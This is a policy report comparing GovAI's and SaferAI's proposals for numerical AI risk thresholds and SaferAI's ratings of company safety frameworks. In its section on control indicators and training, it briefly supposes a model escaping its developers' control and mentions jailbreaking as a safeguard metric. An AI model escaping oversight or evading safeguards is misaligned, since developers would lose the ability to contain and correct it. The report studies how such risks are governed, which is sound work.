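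His finding matters for AI because people don't choose the risk of dying in an epidemic that began with a chatbot's help. One published estimate puts the chance of dying in a road vehicle at 7.7 in 100,000 a year, or about one in 13,000. The comparable acceptable risk from such an epidemic would be 1,000 times lower, about one in 13 million, or roughly 600 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people.

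The method may not measure acceptance at all. Many people drive because they have no other way to get to work, and few know the odds. The calculation also treats 600 separate deaths a year as equal to a one-in-1,000 annual chance of 600,000 deaths at once. Most people and most safety regulators think the second is worse.

Copying another industry avoids some of this, since regulators there have already made the choice and lived with it. The best-known example is the US limit on aircraft failures that would prevent a safe landing, which is one in a billion per flight hour. AI has no equivalent of a flight hour, so limits on accidents that kill many people at once are easier to borrow. But there the industries disagree. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite these yearly limits:

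| | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Switzerland | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The British limits are 100,000 times looser. A yearly chance of one in 10 million would need no further reduction in Britain but would be 100 times the upper limit in Switzerland.

Part of the gap comes from how each country treats large accidents. The upper British limit for transporting dangerous goods is 0.1/N a year for accidents that kill N people or more, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times less likely. The Swiss formula is 0.001/N², so the same accident has to be 100 times less likely. At ten deaths the two limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and at 1,000 deaths by a factor of 100,000. (For the lower British limit, the formula usually quoted is 0.0001/N, which would give one in 10 million instead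 of one in a million.)

The gap is also partly explained by what each limit covers. The Swiss limit applies to a single industrial site or a 100-metre section of road tunnel, while the British one applies to the total risk for communities near roads, railways and ports. Ten kilometres of Swiss tunnel contain 100 sections, which could together carry a risk of one in 10 million and still comply. Counted this way, the gap shrinks to a factor of 1,000.

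A company looking for a precedent could therefore find one for almost any level it chose. It would also have to decide whether one AI model is more like a tunnel section or a national transport system. The borrowed formulas weren't designed for AI's worst cases either. The Swiss limits, for example, stop at 10,000 deaths, far below the harms that AI researchers worry about.

The third method, cost-benefit analysis, tests whether a model's expected benefits exceed its expected harm. It requires a price for a human life, which regulators use in some fields and avoid in others. Righetti's report implies a price of a little over $8 million per life, since he equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion.

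Cost-benefit analysis can produce an answer where there is no precedent, but for AI the answer depends heavily on forecasts. A developer that expects its models to cure diseases and add trillions of dollars to the economy can justify almost any risk this way. The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so a large profit for some people can outweigh a small chance of death for others.

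The methods can be combined, as in the ALARP scheme. Precedent or public attitudes can set the upper and lower limits, and weighing costs against benefits determines how far to reduce risks that fall between them. This keeps optimistic forecasts from justifying a risk above the upper limit.

### What GovAI has added since 2024

GovAI has since put much of its effort into the second step, the link between capabilities and harm. In 2025 Righetti started its threat modelling team. His report showed that a capability could be converted into a rough probability of harm. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, reviewed the report. Their median forecasts were similar to his, but all of them were highly uncertain.

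Another GovAI study surveyed experts and forecasters on how growing AI capabilities would affect the risk of epidemics, and found that models had already passed capability levels that the experts hadn't expected until after 2030. This is a problem for indirect use, which assumes that a developer can finish its risk model before its AI reaches the threshold.

According to GovAI, one of its studies raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model. These policies loosen the requirements on a company when a rival adds to the danger, whereas a fixed limit on total risk would become harder to meet. For 2026, GovAI planned more work on competitors' models, on audits of developers, and on biological threats "to inform the choice of relevant thresholds".

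The most detailed attempt at the second step comes from outside GovAI. For each type of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from a success. They subtract the same product without AI and add up the differences across all types of attack.

In their main calculations, AI increases the number of attacks, which raises N, and for some types of attack it also raises P. They hold h fixed. P can change quickly because an intruder has to complete several stages, and P is the product of the chances of completing each one, given success in the earlier ones. With five stages at 80 percent each, for example, P is 33 percent. If a better model raises each stage to 90 percent, P becomes 59 percent, and expected harm rises by 80 percent even if the number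 of attacks stays the same. A capability threshold that covers one skill at a time could miss this increase because no single stage has changed much.

They also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and freely downloadable models can count as more than 1, since anyone can remove their protections. One risk limit therefore gives different capability thresholds for different types of release. If restricted access cuts the harm to a fifth, a developer can give vetted customers a model with five times the potential for harm of one it could offer through a public interface.

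Anterola and colleagues chose all the attack volumes, success rates and release factors themselves, as illustrations, and they say the calculation shouldn't decide releases. Their total for existing cybercrime has a firmer basis. It comes from Kamile Lukosiute, John Halstead and Righetti, who have all worked at GovAI. They estimate global damage at about $500 billion a year, but with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

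### Whether companies have adopted it

Companies follow the third part of the recommendation, and did so before GovAI made it. Every policy published by August 2024 used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025.

Among the largest developers, Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a risk threshold in its 2025 framework. Its cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood and severity, and it is the quantity GovAI would limit, but DeepMind doesn't set a maximum. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe abilities, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's "High"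 threshold without reaching DeepMind's.

Meta's "risk thresholds" partly match the idea. In the passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta places a model at its "critical" threshold if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. Meta says this avoids overstating the danger based on a capability alone. But the threshold depends on whether the model makes a scenario possible, and Meta gives no probability that anyone would carry it out.

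GovAI has had more visible influence on regulation. Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice as a vice-chair. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the US non-profit's comparison of AI companies, summarises one of the code's measures as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". Companies that sign the code must also explain how these thresholds guide their decisions. This resembles GovAI's first step, although the code lets companies describe risk in words.

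GovAI also gives companies feedback on their frameworks, mostly in private, so some may use risk thresholds internally without saying so. None of the three public cyber policies that Anterola and colleagues compared includes a likelihood. With no company limit to work from, they took their benchmark from Californian and New York law, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Those laws set a severity but no maximum likelihood.

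## SaferAI's proposal: a numerical risk tolerance that comes first

Californian and New York law defines a catastrophe but does not limit how likely a developer may make one. SaferAI wants developers to set a numerical limit before anything else. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer would commit to a maximum level of risk, then use it to decide which tests to run, how strong its safeguards must be and when to stop.

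### Two ways to state the tolerance

SaferAI prefers to express risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, as industries like nuclear power do. Its template is a chance of less than X percent a year of causing $Y million in economic damage. A developer that publishes both X and Y gives more information than one that publishes only their product, which doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare huge ones. For example, a 10 percent yearly chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing $100 billion both give an expected loss of $100 million a year.

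For harms that are hard to express as a number, SaferAI suggests describing a scenario in words and attaching a numerical probability to it, such as no more than a "10% chance per year that an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) SaferAI sees this as a short-term approach while full quantification remains difficult.

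The example doesn't specify how severe the damage must be. An hour's outage at one water plant damages critical infrastructure, and so does a month-long national blackout, so two companies could adopt the same wording and accept very different risks. The limit is also permissive. At 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is 65 percent. The aviation limit that the same paper cites equals one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and his co-authors use 10 percent only to illustrate the form of a risk tolerance and don't defend the number.

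A tolerance in either form is a preference that does not change with test results. Campos, commenting online as simeon_c, has complained that AI safety researchers use "risk thresholds" to mean both measurements of risk and the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. He thinks this confusion has hidden some unreasonable choices.

### Measuring risk and measuring control

The developer then has to translate its tolerance into things its staff can measure. SaferAI uses two kinds of indicator for this.

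A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of the level of risk. The most important KRI is what the model can do, so a capability threshold in an existing safety framework is a KRI threshold in SaferAI's terms. Developers should also watch for signs outside the company, such as growing use of language models by cybercriminals or new software tools that make an existing model more effective. After release, they can count real incidents. Campos, again as simeon_c, suggests a threshold based on monitoring, for example that fewer than five bioterrorists a year manage to "jailbreak" the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards).

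A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work, and its threshold is a minimum that the developer must reach. Campos and colleagues want KCIs for three types of safeguard:

- *Containment* keeps people from stealing the model and the model from escaping. Where no continuous measure exists, developers can use security levels graded by which attackers could get in, with outside auditors checking the result.
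- *Deployment measures* limit misuse and accidents. Possible KCIs are the model's score on a set of jailbreaking attempts, or the number of jailbroken conversations a month.
- *Assurance processes* provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. One possible KCI is the share of the model's internal components that researchers can reverse engineer. The authors concede that in early 2025 no such process offered strong guarantees for language models.

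The thresholds come in pairs. If a model reaches a KRI threshold, the developer must meet the matching KCI threshold. The developer can therefore decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it.

A risk model links the two halves of each pair. SaferAI suggests, for example, surveying experts about which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. The tasks they choose then make up a test whose score has a real-world meaning from the start.

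The paper also gives a fictional pair. Once a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer needs "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. (The printed sentence has damages "below $500M", evidently a slip.) The security level measures protection against theft, so it would not stop a customer from using the model for an attack through the developer's own service. A real framework would also need a deployment KCI at the same score.

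### Any two determine the third

Take R(c, s) again as the estimated risk at capability c with safeguards s, and L as the tolerance. Risk rises with capability and falls as safeguards improve, so the boundary R(c, s) = L ties the three together:

- L and c determine the weakest safeguards the developer may use.
- L and s determine the most capable model it may build.
- c and s determine the level of risk it has accepted, whether or not it meant to.

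A company that publishes a capability threshold and a list of safeguards has therefore chosen a risk tolerance without stating it. SaferAI made this point in an earlier post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, and it is the group's main reason for wanting the number made public.

In theory, a developer can stay within its risk tolerance by improving safeguards or by limiting its models' capabilities. Campos and colleagues argue that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice the developer usually has to treat its safeguards as fixed and control risk by limiting capabilities.

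The fixed tolerance is also why SaferAI's proposal includes a stop. If a model has reached a KRI threshold and the developer can't meet the matching KCI threshold, the developer has nothing left to adjust except the tolerance, which it has promised not to exceed. It must then pause development until its controls are good enough. An aircraft poses little danger to the public until it flies, but an AI model can cause harm while it is still in training, for instance by escaping its developers' control, and stopping only the release would not prevent this.

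### Working back from a limit to a safeguard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 criminal groups each use a developer's model for two attacks a year on critical infrastructure, and that each attack has a 1 percent chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), part of SaferAI's later work, models risk using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. In this example, the scenario fixes the damage.

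With n independent attempts and a chance p of success on each, the yearly chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For 40 attempts at 1 percent, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33 percent.

Now suppose the tolerance is 10 percent a year. The safeguards can let through at most m attempts, where 0.99<sup>m</sup> = 0.9, so m is about 10.5. They must stop the other 29.5 of the 40 attempts, or 74 percent, which is the KCI threshold. If the tolerance is 1 percent, only one of the 40 attempts may get through, so the safeguards must stop 97.5 percent.

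The same calculation works in the other directions. If the best available safeguards stop only half the attempts, 20 get through, and the yearly risk is 18 percent. To return to 10 percent, the developer would have to keep its model weak enough that each of those 20 succeeds about one time in 190 instead of one in 100. And if a company releases the original model with safeguards that stop 90 percent of attempts, it has accepted a risk of about 4 percent a year, even if it has never published a tolerance.

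The answers depend heavily on the assumed number of attempts:

| Assumption | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share to stop for a 10% limit | Share to stop for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 attempts, 1% success | 33% | 74% | 97.5% |
| 80 attempts, 1% success | 55% | 87% | 98.75% |
| 80 attempts, 2% success | 80% | 93.5% | 99.4% |

When attempts double, the share that safeguards can allow through halves. A developer that built safeguards to stop 74 percent of attempts and then saw 80 attempts instead of 40 would face a risk of about 19 percent, nearly twice its limit.

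That could happen without any change in the model, for example if the developer cut its prices or opened its service to more countries. SaferAI accepts that thresholds should combine capabilities with the conditions of deployment, including how many copies of a model are running. It left these conditions out to keep the framework simple for developers.

The developer can solve part of the problem by stating the KCI as a count instead of a share. If the KCI is that no more than ten assisted attacks a year get through, meeting it keeps the risk under 10 percent whether criminals try 40 times or 80, as long as each attempt is no more likely to succeed. The authors suggest counting jailbroken conversations, which would be a KCI of this kind. But a developer can only count the attacks it notices, and those that get past its safeguards are the hardest to notice.

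The table's last row shows the case where a better model attracts more attackers as well as helping each one. Murray and colleagues expect attempts to increase as success becomes more likely, but their method doesn't yet include this link, so it could understate the safeguards a stronger model needs.

The remaining risk depends on which attempts the safeguards stop, as well as how many. Suppose four of the 40 attempts come from skilled groups with a 5.5 percent chance of success, and the other 36 come from amateurs with a 0.5 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent. A filter that stops 30 amateur attempts and no skilled ones stops 75 percent of attempts and so meets the KCI threshold, but the remaining risk is about 23 percent. The developer would need separate KCIs for the two kinds of attacker, or a filter it had tested against the skilled ones.

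A single scenario also covers only some of the ways to cause the harm. Murray and colleagues propose that a developer work out how the scenario relates to the wider category, scale the general limit down to fit it, determine what safeguards the scaled limit requires, and measure whether its actual safeguards are good enough. If this scenario accounted for half of the danger to infrastructure, its share of a 10 percent limit would be about 5 percent, and the safeguards would have to stop 87 percent of attempts.

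### Who sets the tolerance

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until then, they want each developer to publish its own, after consulting the public and seeking any available official guidance. A developer that departs significantly from the norms of other industries should justify it, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. SaferAI later made this a criterion for grading companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The requirement leaves developers a lot of room, since British and Swiss limits on large accidents differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

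SaferAI also argues that a tolerance would make regulators' work easier, because AI changes too fast for them to keep an official list of capabilities and safeguards up to date. GovAI points out that regulators would then have to check each company's risk estimates, which takes a lot of effort and expertise, and might have to produce their own. So although a numerical rule would be easier to write than a list of capabilities, it would be harder to enforce.

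Once a developer has a risk tolerance, SaferAI suggests dividing it among capabilities like a budget. A company that wants to lead in coding might allocate more of its budget to cyberattack risk and less to other dangers. This makes the company face its trade-offs, but it also implies that any risk within the budget is acceptable. The British ALARP principle is stricter in this respect, because operators in its middle band must keep reducing risk even when they are under the upper limit.

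### Work before training

SaferAI believes its process needn't delay new models, because developers can do most of the work before the final training run. While planning a model, a developer can list the known risks, build risk models, set its tolerance and choose the paired thresholds. It can also predict which KRI thresholds the model will cross by using scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with the computing power used in training. That leaves time for safeguards that take long to build, such as protection against theft. Doing this work early also separates it from release deadlines, when companies are most tempted to compromise.

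During training, the developer still has to measure the KRIs and conduct open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. SaferAI gives the example of a model that can read very long documents. It might help with a biological weapon by using material that a user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. After a discovery like this, the developer has to revisit its risk model, and possibly its thresholds.

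The schedule depends on good forecasts. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected models to match expert virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but models had already done so. A developer that made the same mistake would cross a threshold years before the matching safeguards were ready, and SaferAI's rule would then require it to stop.

### Who answers for the risk inside the company

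A limit does little good if the executives who want to release a model also decide whether it complies. Campos and colleagues borrow a remedy from banks and listed companies, which divide the work among several people:

- A *risk owner* is a senior manager who is responsible for one particular risk.
- A *chief risk officer* runs the risk management process and challenges the risk owners, but doesn't make the risk decisions.
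- The *board*, usually through an audit or risk committee, oversees senior management. A separate body can do this too, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- *Internal auditors* test whether the process works and report to the board's audit committee. *External auditors* cover technical subjects that the internal team doesn't understand well enough.

The company also keeps a risk register that lists each risk's owner, indicators, and planned actions, along with the level of risk before and after safeguards for the company's riskiest model. In the example above, the entry would show 33 percent before safeguards and the remaining risk after them. A board member could then compare the remaining risk with the 10 percent limit without interpreting test scores.

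These arrangements are common in other industries, but the paper gives no evidence of how well they would restrain an AI company. The risk owner, the chief risk officer and the board all work for the company that sets the tolerance, and until a regulator intervenes, nobody outside the company can enforce a halt.

### How it differs from GovAI's proposal

SaferAI and GovAI both want to base every capability trigger on an estimate of risk, and would have staff check test results rather than probabilities when a new model is ready. They disagree about how binding the risk limit should be.

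GovAI lets a numerical risk limit inform decisions without determining them. A company following GovAI's advice might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its limit, but keep the threshold because the capability is very useful or because it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. SaferAI's rule would require the company to strengthen its safeguards or stop. In the example, the company's safeguards stop half the attacks, leaving an 18 percent risk against a 10 percent limit. Under GovAI's approach, that company could continue once it had weighed the excess risk against other factors.

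SaferAI's rule is harder to evade, but it relies more on numbers that both groups consider poor. Campos and colleagues admit that current methods can't rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. They also don't specify how confident a developer must be. In the example, if the chance of success per attack were 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the risk would be under 8 percent and the developer could meet a 10 percent limit without safeguards. If it were 5 percent, the safeguards would have to stop 95 percent of attempts. A developer whose experts gave answers across that range could justify either carrying on or halting.

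### Objections and SaferAI's answers

SaferAI argues that companies already rely on risk estimates without admitting it, in reply to the objection that it makes no sense to halt a company because of a number nobody can estimate. Its earlier post describes a conversation that its staff say they have had many times. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5 percent and, when pressed, calls 5 percent acceptable because doing nothing seems at least as risky. SaferAI concludes that the two disagree about both the odds and the acceptable level of risk, and that no test of the model can settle the second disagreement.

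This is a good argument for writing the number down but a weaker one for an automatic halt, because stating a guess explicitly doesn't make it more accurate.

SaferAI also answers that estimates improve with use. When nuclear engineers began to calculate the probability of accidents, the early figures were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods, invited criticism and eventually led to safer reactors. Papadatos makes the same comparison when introducing SaferAI's nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which he calls a first attempt. Numbers also make errors easier to spot. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, the modellers know they need to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong. This check works for common cybercrime, which produces yearly figures,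 but much less well for a rare catastrophe, because a year without one is likely under both good and bad estimates.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, raises a different problem in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It argues that lists of dangerous scenarios and their warning signs are bound to be incomplete, possibly in ways that prove fatal, because a system that surpasses people could do things nobody would think to list. SaferAI's process begins with scenarios, so the criticism applies to it as well. Its main defence is open-ended red teaming, which can reveal a new ability such as reading long documents but is much less likely to reveal a danger that appears only in a model more capable than its testers. For such models the framework relies on assurance processes, which SaferAI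 says don't exist yet.

A commenter on SaferAI's post questioned its focus on leading companies, arguing that freely available models will catch up, so the same harms would arrive a few years later even if every large developer behaved well. Campos and colleagues ask developers to watch for outside changes, which would show that the danger was growing but wouldn't reduce it. They define a tolerance as the total risk from AI that society will accept, which could cover every developer at once. But their method for dividing a risk budget applies within a single company, and they don't explain how several companies, or the publishers of free models, would share one.

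## The charge that capability thresholds are unjustified, and the ratings behind it

SaferAI argues for a numerical risk tolerance partly because, it says, developers publish capability thresholds and matching safeguards without showing that a model at the threshold, with those safeguards in place, stays below any stated level of risk. The level of risk they accept is therefore implicit. An outsider can check whether a model has reached the threshold, and perhaps whether the company has installed the safeguards, but not whether the safeguards are enough.

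### Three separate complaints

The charge combines three complaints, and one can apply to a company without the others. As before, L is the limit on risk and R is the estimated risk.

- *No limit.* The company doesn't publish L.
- *No link to harm.* The company doesn't publish R at its threshold, or any reasoning from which a reader could work it out.
- *Vague wording.* The company describes the capability or the safeguards so loosely that two honest testers could disagree about whether a model qualifies. The usual example is "meaningful uplift", where uplift means the extra help that a model gives an attacker.

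One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is precise enough to check by measuring elapsed time, but it is still open to the other two complaints. It applies when the company can make a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months. SaferAI's assessors found no advance justification for where OpenAI sets its thresholds, so a reader can't tell why this one is a fifth of the time and not half.

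R would be the more useful of the two missing quantities to outsiders, because they could compare a developer's published estimate with whatever limit they thought right. If the developer published only a limit, they would have to trust that it was complying.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise worded as vaguely as "meaningful uplift".

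### The ratings of 2024 and 2025

SaferAI began rating companies in October 2024, when it gave six AI developers grades out of 5 for their red teaming, threat modelling and risk reduction (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind got "weak", Meta and Mistral AI got "very weak", and xAI got 0. SaferAI reserved "strong" for grades above 4.

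Campos told Chow that xAI scored 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management. A company with excellent private procedures could have got the same grade. Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments carry out their own assessments. SaferAI's main funders at the time were the non-profit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

In the second round, in July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentages. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Google DeepMind had dropped behind OpenAI. Campos said Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

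Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, or 44 percent, in 2024 to 35 percent in July, but SaferAI had probably narrowed the set of documents it counted by then. The fall therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's risk management got worse. For the 2024 grades, SaferAI considered every public document, including research papers. In a later study of twelve companies, it counted only safety frameworks, and the July scores are all within two points of that study's.

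### The study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI published its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and four colleagues assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised at the Seoul summit. They scored each company on each of 65 criteria, from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (exemplary). The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

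Overall scores run from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

Three of the study's scores correspond closely to the three complaints:

| Company | Overall score | States a risk tolerance | Shows that trigger and safeguard keep risk below it | Defines triggers in numbers |
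|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 50% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
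| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The companies have different weaknesses. Meta does best at stating a tolerance but defines none of its triggers numerically. Google DeepMind does the most to connect its safeguards to harm but scores only 4 percent on tolerance, because it links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

Meta scored 22 percent on risk tolerance, mostly for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 13 percent for specifying a level of severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI scored 16 percent, mainly for defining severe harm. None of the three states what probability of such an outcome it would accept, and no company in the study expresses its tolerance as both a severity and a probability. No company described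 consulting the public or a regulator about how much risk to tolerate, though Google DeepMind scored 10 percent on that point for drawing on research and industry forums.

The scoring rules partly explain why every company scores below 25 percent. A list of unacceptable outcomes can earn at most about 27 percent of the marks for tolerance, because most of the rest require a probability. The low scores therefore largely reflect the fact that nobody has published a probability. Even these scores may be generous, since a list of disasters that a company hopes to avoid doesn't show how much risk it accepts.

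**The link between trigger and safeguard.** Google DeepMind received its 50 percent rating for its reasoning about theft. The company pairs its thresholds with graded security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, and explains that someone who stole a sufficiently capable model could use it to build more powerful ones. That is a reason to increase security as capability grows, but it doesn't show how much security is enough.

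Stelling and colleagues say that no company "attempts" to justify its pairs, and they list this as a common gap. The claim goes further than their scores, which give Google DeepMind half marks for partly justifying its pairs. Their evidence does support the narrower claim that no company shows its pairs keep the remaining risk below a stated limit, which a company can't do without first stating one.

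Much of the material needed for such a demonstration is also missing. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or the causal steps behind them. xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon is the most detailed. No company attaches a probability or severity score to its risk models.

Eight of the twelve companies score 10 percent or less for putting their triggers in numbers. Their safeguards against misuse are even harder to test, because no company sets a measurable target such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Meta promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but doesn't define "moderate". Anthropic's 2025 policy requires that, at ASL-3, people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Campos had objected in 2023 that nobody could tell what Anthropic meant by "unlikely", and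 "highly unlikely" still leaves that unclear.

### How far the scores support the charge

The overall scores are poor evidence for the charge because they mostly measure other things. The three scores in the table make up about 14 percent of the total, and tolerance alone makes up just under 9 percent. The rest covers matters like security measures, audits, board committees and protection for whistleblowers. Leaving tolerance out would raise Anthropic from 34 to about 37 percent and a typical company from 18 to about 19, so a developer can't dismiss its low total by arguing that numerical tolerances are unreasonable.

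Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, not their practices, and a company may do more or less in private than it publishes. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing those results. This limitation weakens the ranking more than the charge that thresholds are unjustified, because the charge is that outsiders have nothing to check. But the study also excluded model cards and research papers, which outsiders can read and where a developer might explain its thresholds.

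The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covers some of that evidence. It reports that model cards had improved slightly at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but one of its reviewers warned that the reasoning connecting a test to the risk it was meant to measure was "usually absent". Although this is one person's judgement, it suggests that a wider search would have found little more.

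The study also records whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could set its capability thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. The remedy SaferAI wants has the same problem. A company with a typical tolerance score of 7 percent could add a sentence for each risk that gave a maximum yearly probability and an amount of damage. If SaferAI gave full marks for this, the company's tolerance score would rise to 80 percent and its total from 18 to about 24, enough to tie for third place. The company wouldn't have estimated any risk or changed any safeguard.

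The scores involve considerable judgement. One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers worked from existing scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had scored the frameworks separately. The scale goes from 10 to 25 to 50 percent, so a small difference of opinion can double a score. To their credit, the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check the reasons for any of them, including Google DeepMind's.

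SaferAI has two conflicts of interest in these ratings. It took the criteria from its own framework, so it graded companies on how closely their frameworks resembled its proposal. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. SaferAI also worked on G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The study discloses this work in a footnote.

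SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, but this conflict of interest casts doubt on the ranking more than on the charge. G42 got 90 percent on several criteria, including security requirements, its management risk committee and external audits, but 7 percent on tolerance, the same as Anthropic. G42 didn't publish a probability even with SaferAI's help.

The figure of 54 percent shows that companies could improve a lot by copying one another, but not on risk tolerance, where adopting every best existing practice would give a company 23 percent, one point more than Meta already has. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is adoption, since banks and nuclear operators worked out the methods long ago, while in risk analysis the methods may not exist yet. If so, part of the charge is that companies haven't done something nobody knows how to do. That is a much better excuse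 for the missing estimates than for the missing limits, because setting a limit requires a decision, not a new method.

The composite may also overstate what is practical. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the highest score. Smaller companies may make ambitious promises more easily because they are less likely to build models that would require them to keep those promises.

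Replies from the companies are scarce. Chow quoted none in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues describe their internal reviews but no step in which companies could comment on their scores. Some statements in the frameworks come close to a reply. Meta wrote that it hoped publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Cohere left the dangers of autonomous AI out of its framework, arguing that the methods for studying their likelihood are immature. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI scored at 34 percent and published a long explanation of its reasons.

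### Assessments by others

Several other groups have assessed the same companies, but they add less independent evidence about whether the thresholds are justified than one might expect from the number of groups.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) contains scores for five companies on criteria with the same wording and numbering as SaferAI's. The institute also compared frameworks under the heading "Setting a Risk Tolerance", which SaferAI uses too. Treating the two organizations' ratings as separate confirmations would therefore count one set of criteria twice.

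The institute's expert panel, which is more independent, also gave low grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies and gave none better than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index describes the latest frameworks as having "weak teeth" and says they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". The second criticism is milder than SaferAI's finding that no company states a probability. But the two may not conflict, because a threshold can be quantitative, like OpenAI's threshold of a fifth of the time, without being a limit on risk.

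Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI put them almost level. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments, where Meta is more explicit. According to Stelling and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Matteo Pistillo also found threshold definitions unclear.

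In April 2026, UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a set of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. eWeek reports that the assessment found "varying levels of alignment" and called for stronger documentation and controls in areas that include risk assessment and the management of models after release. eWeek mentions no finding on risk limits. The reported findings are compatible with the charge but don't establish it, since a company that has a risk limit can still need better documentation of its tests.

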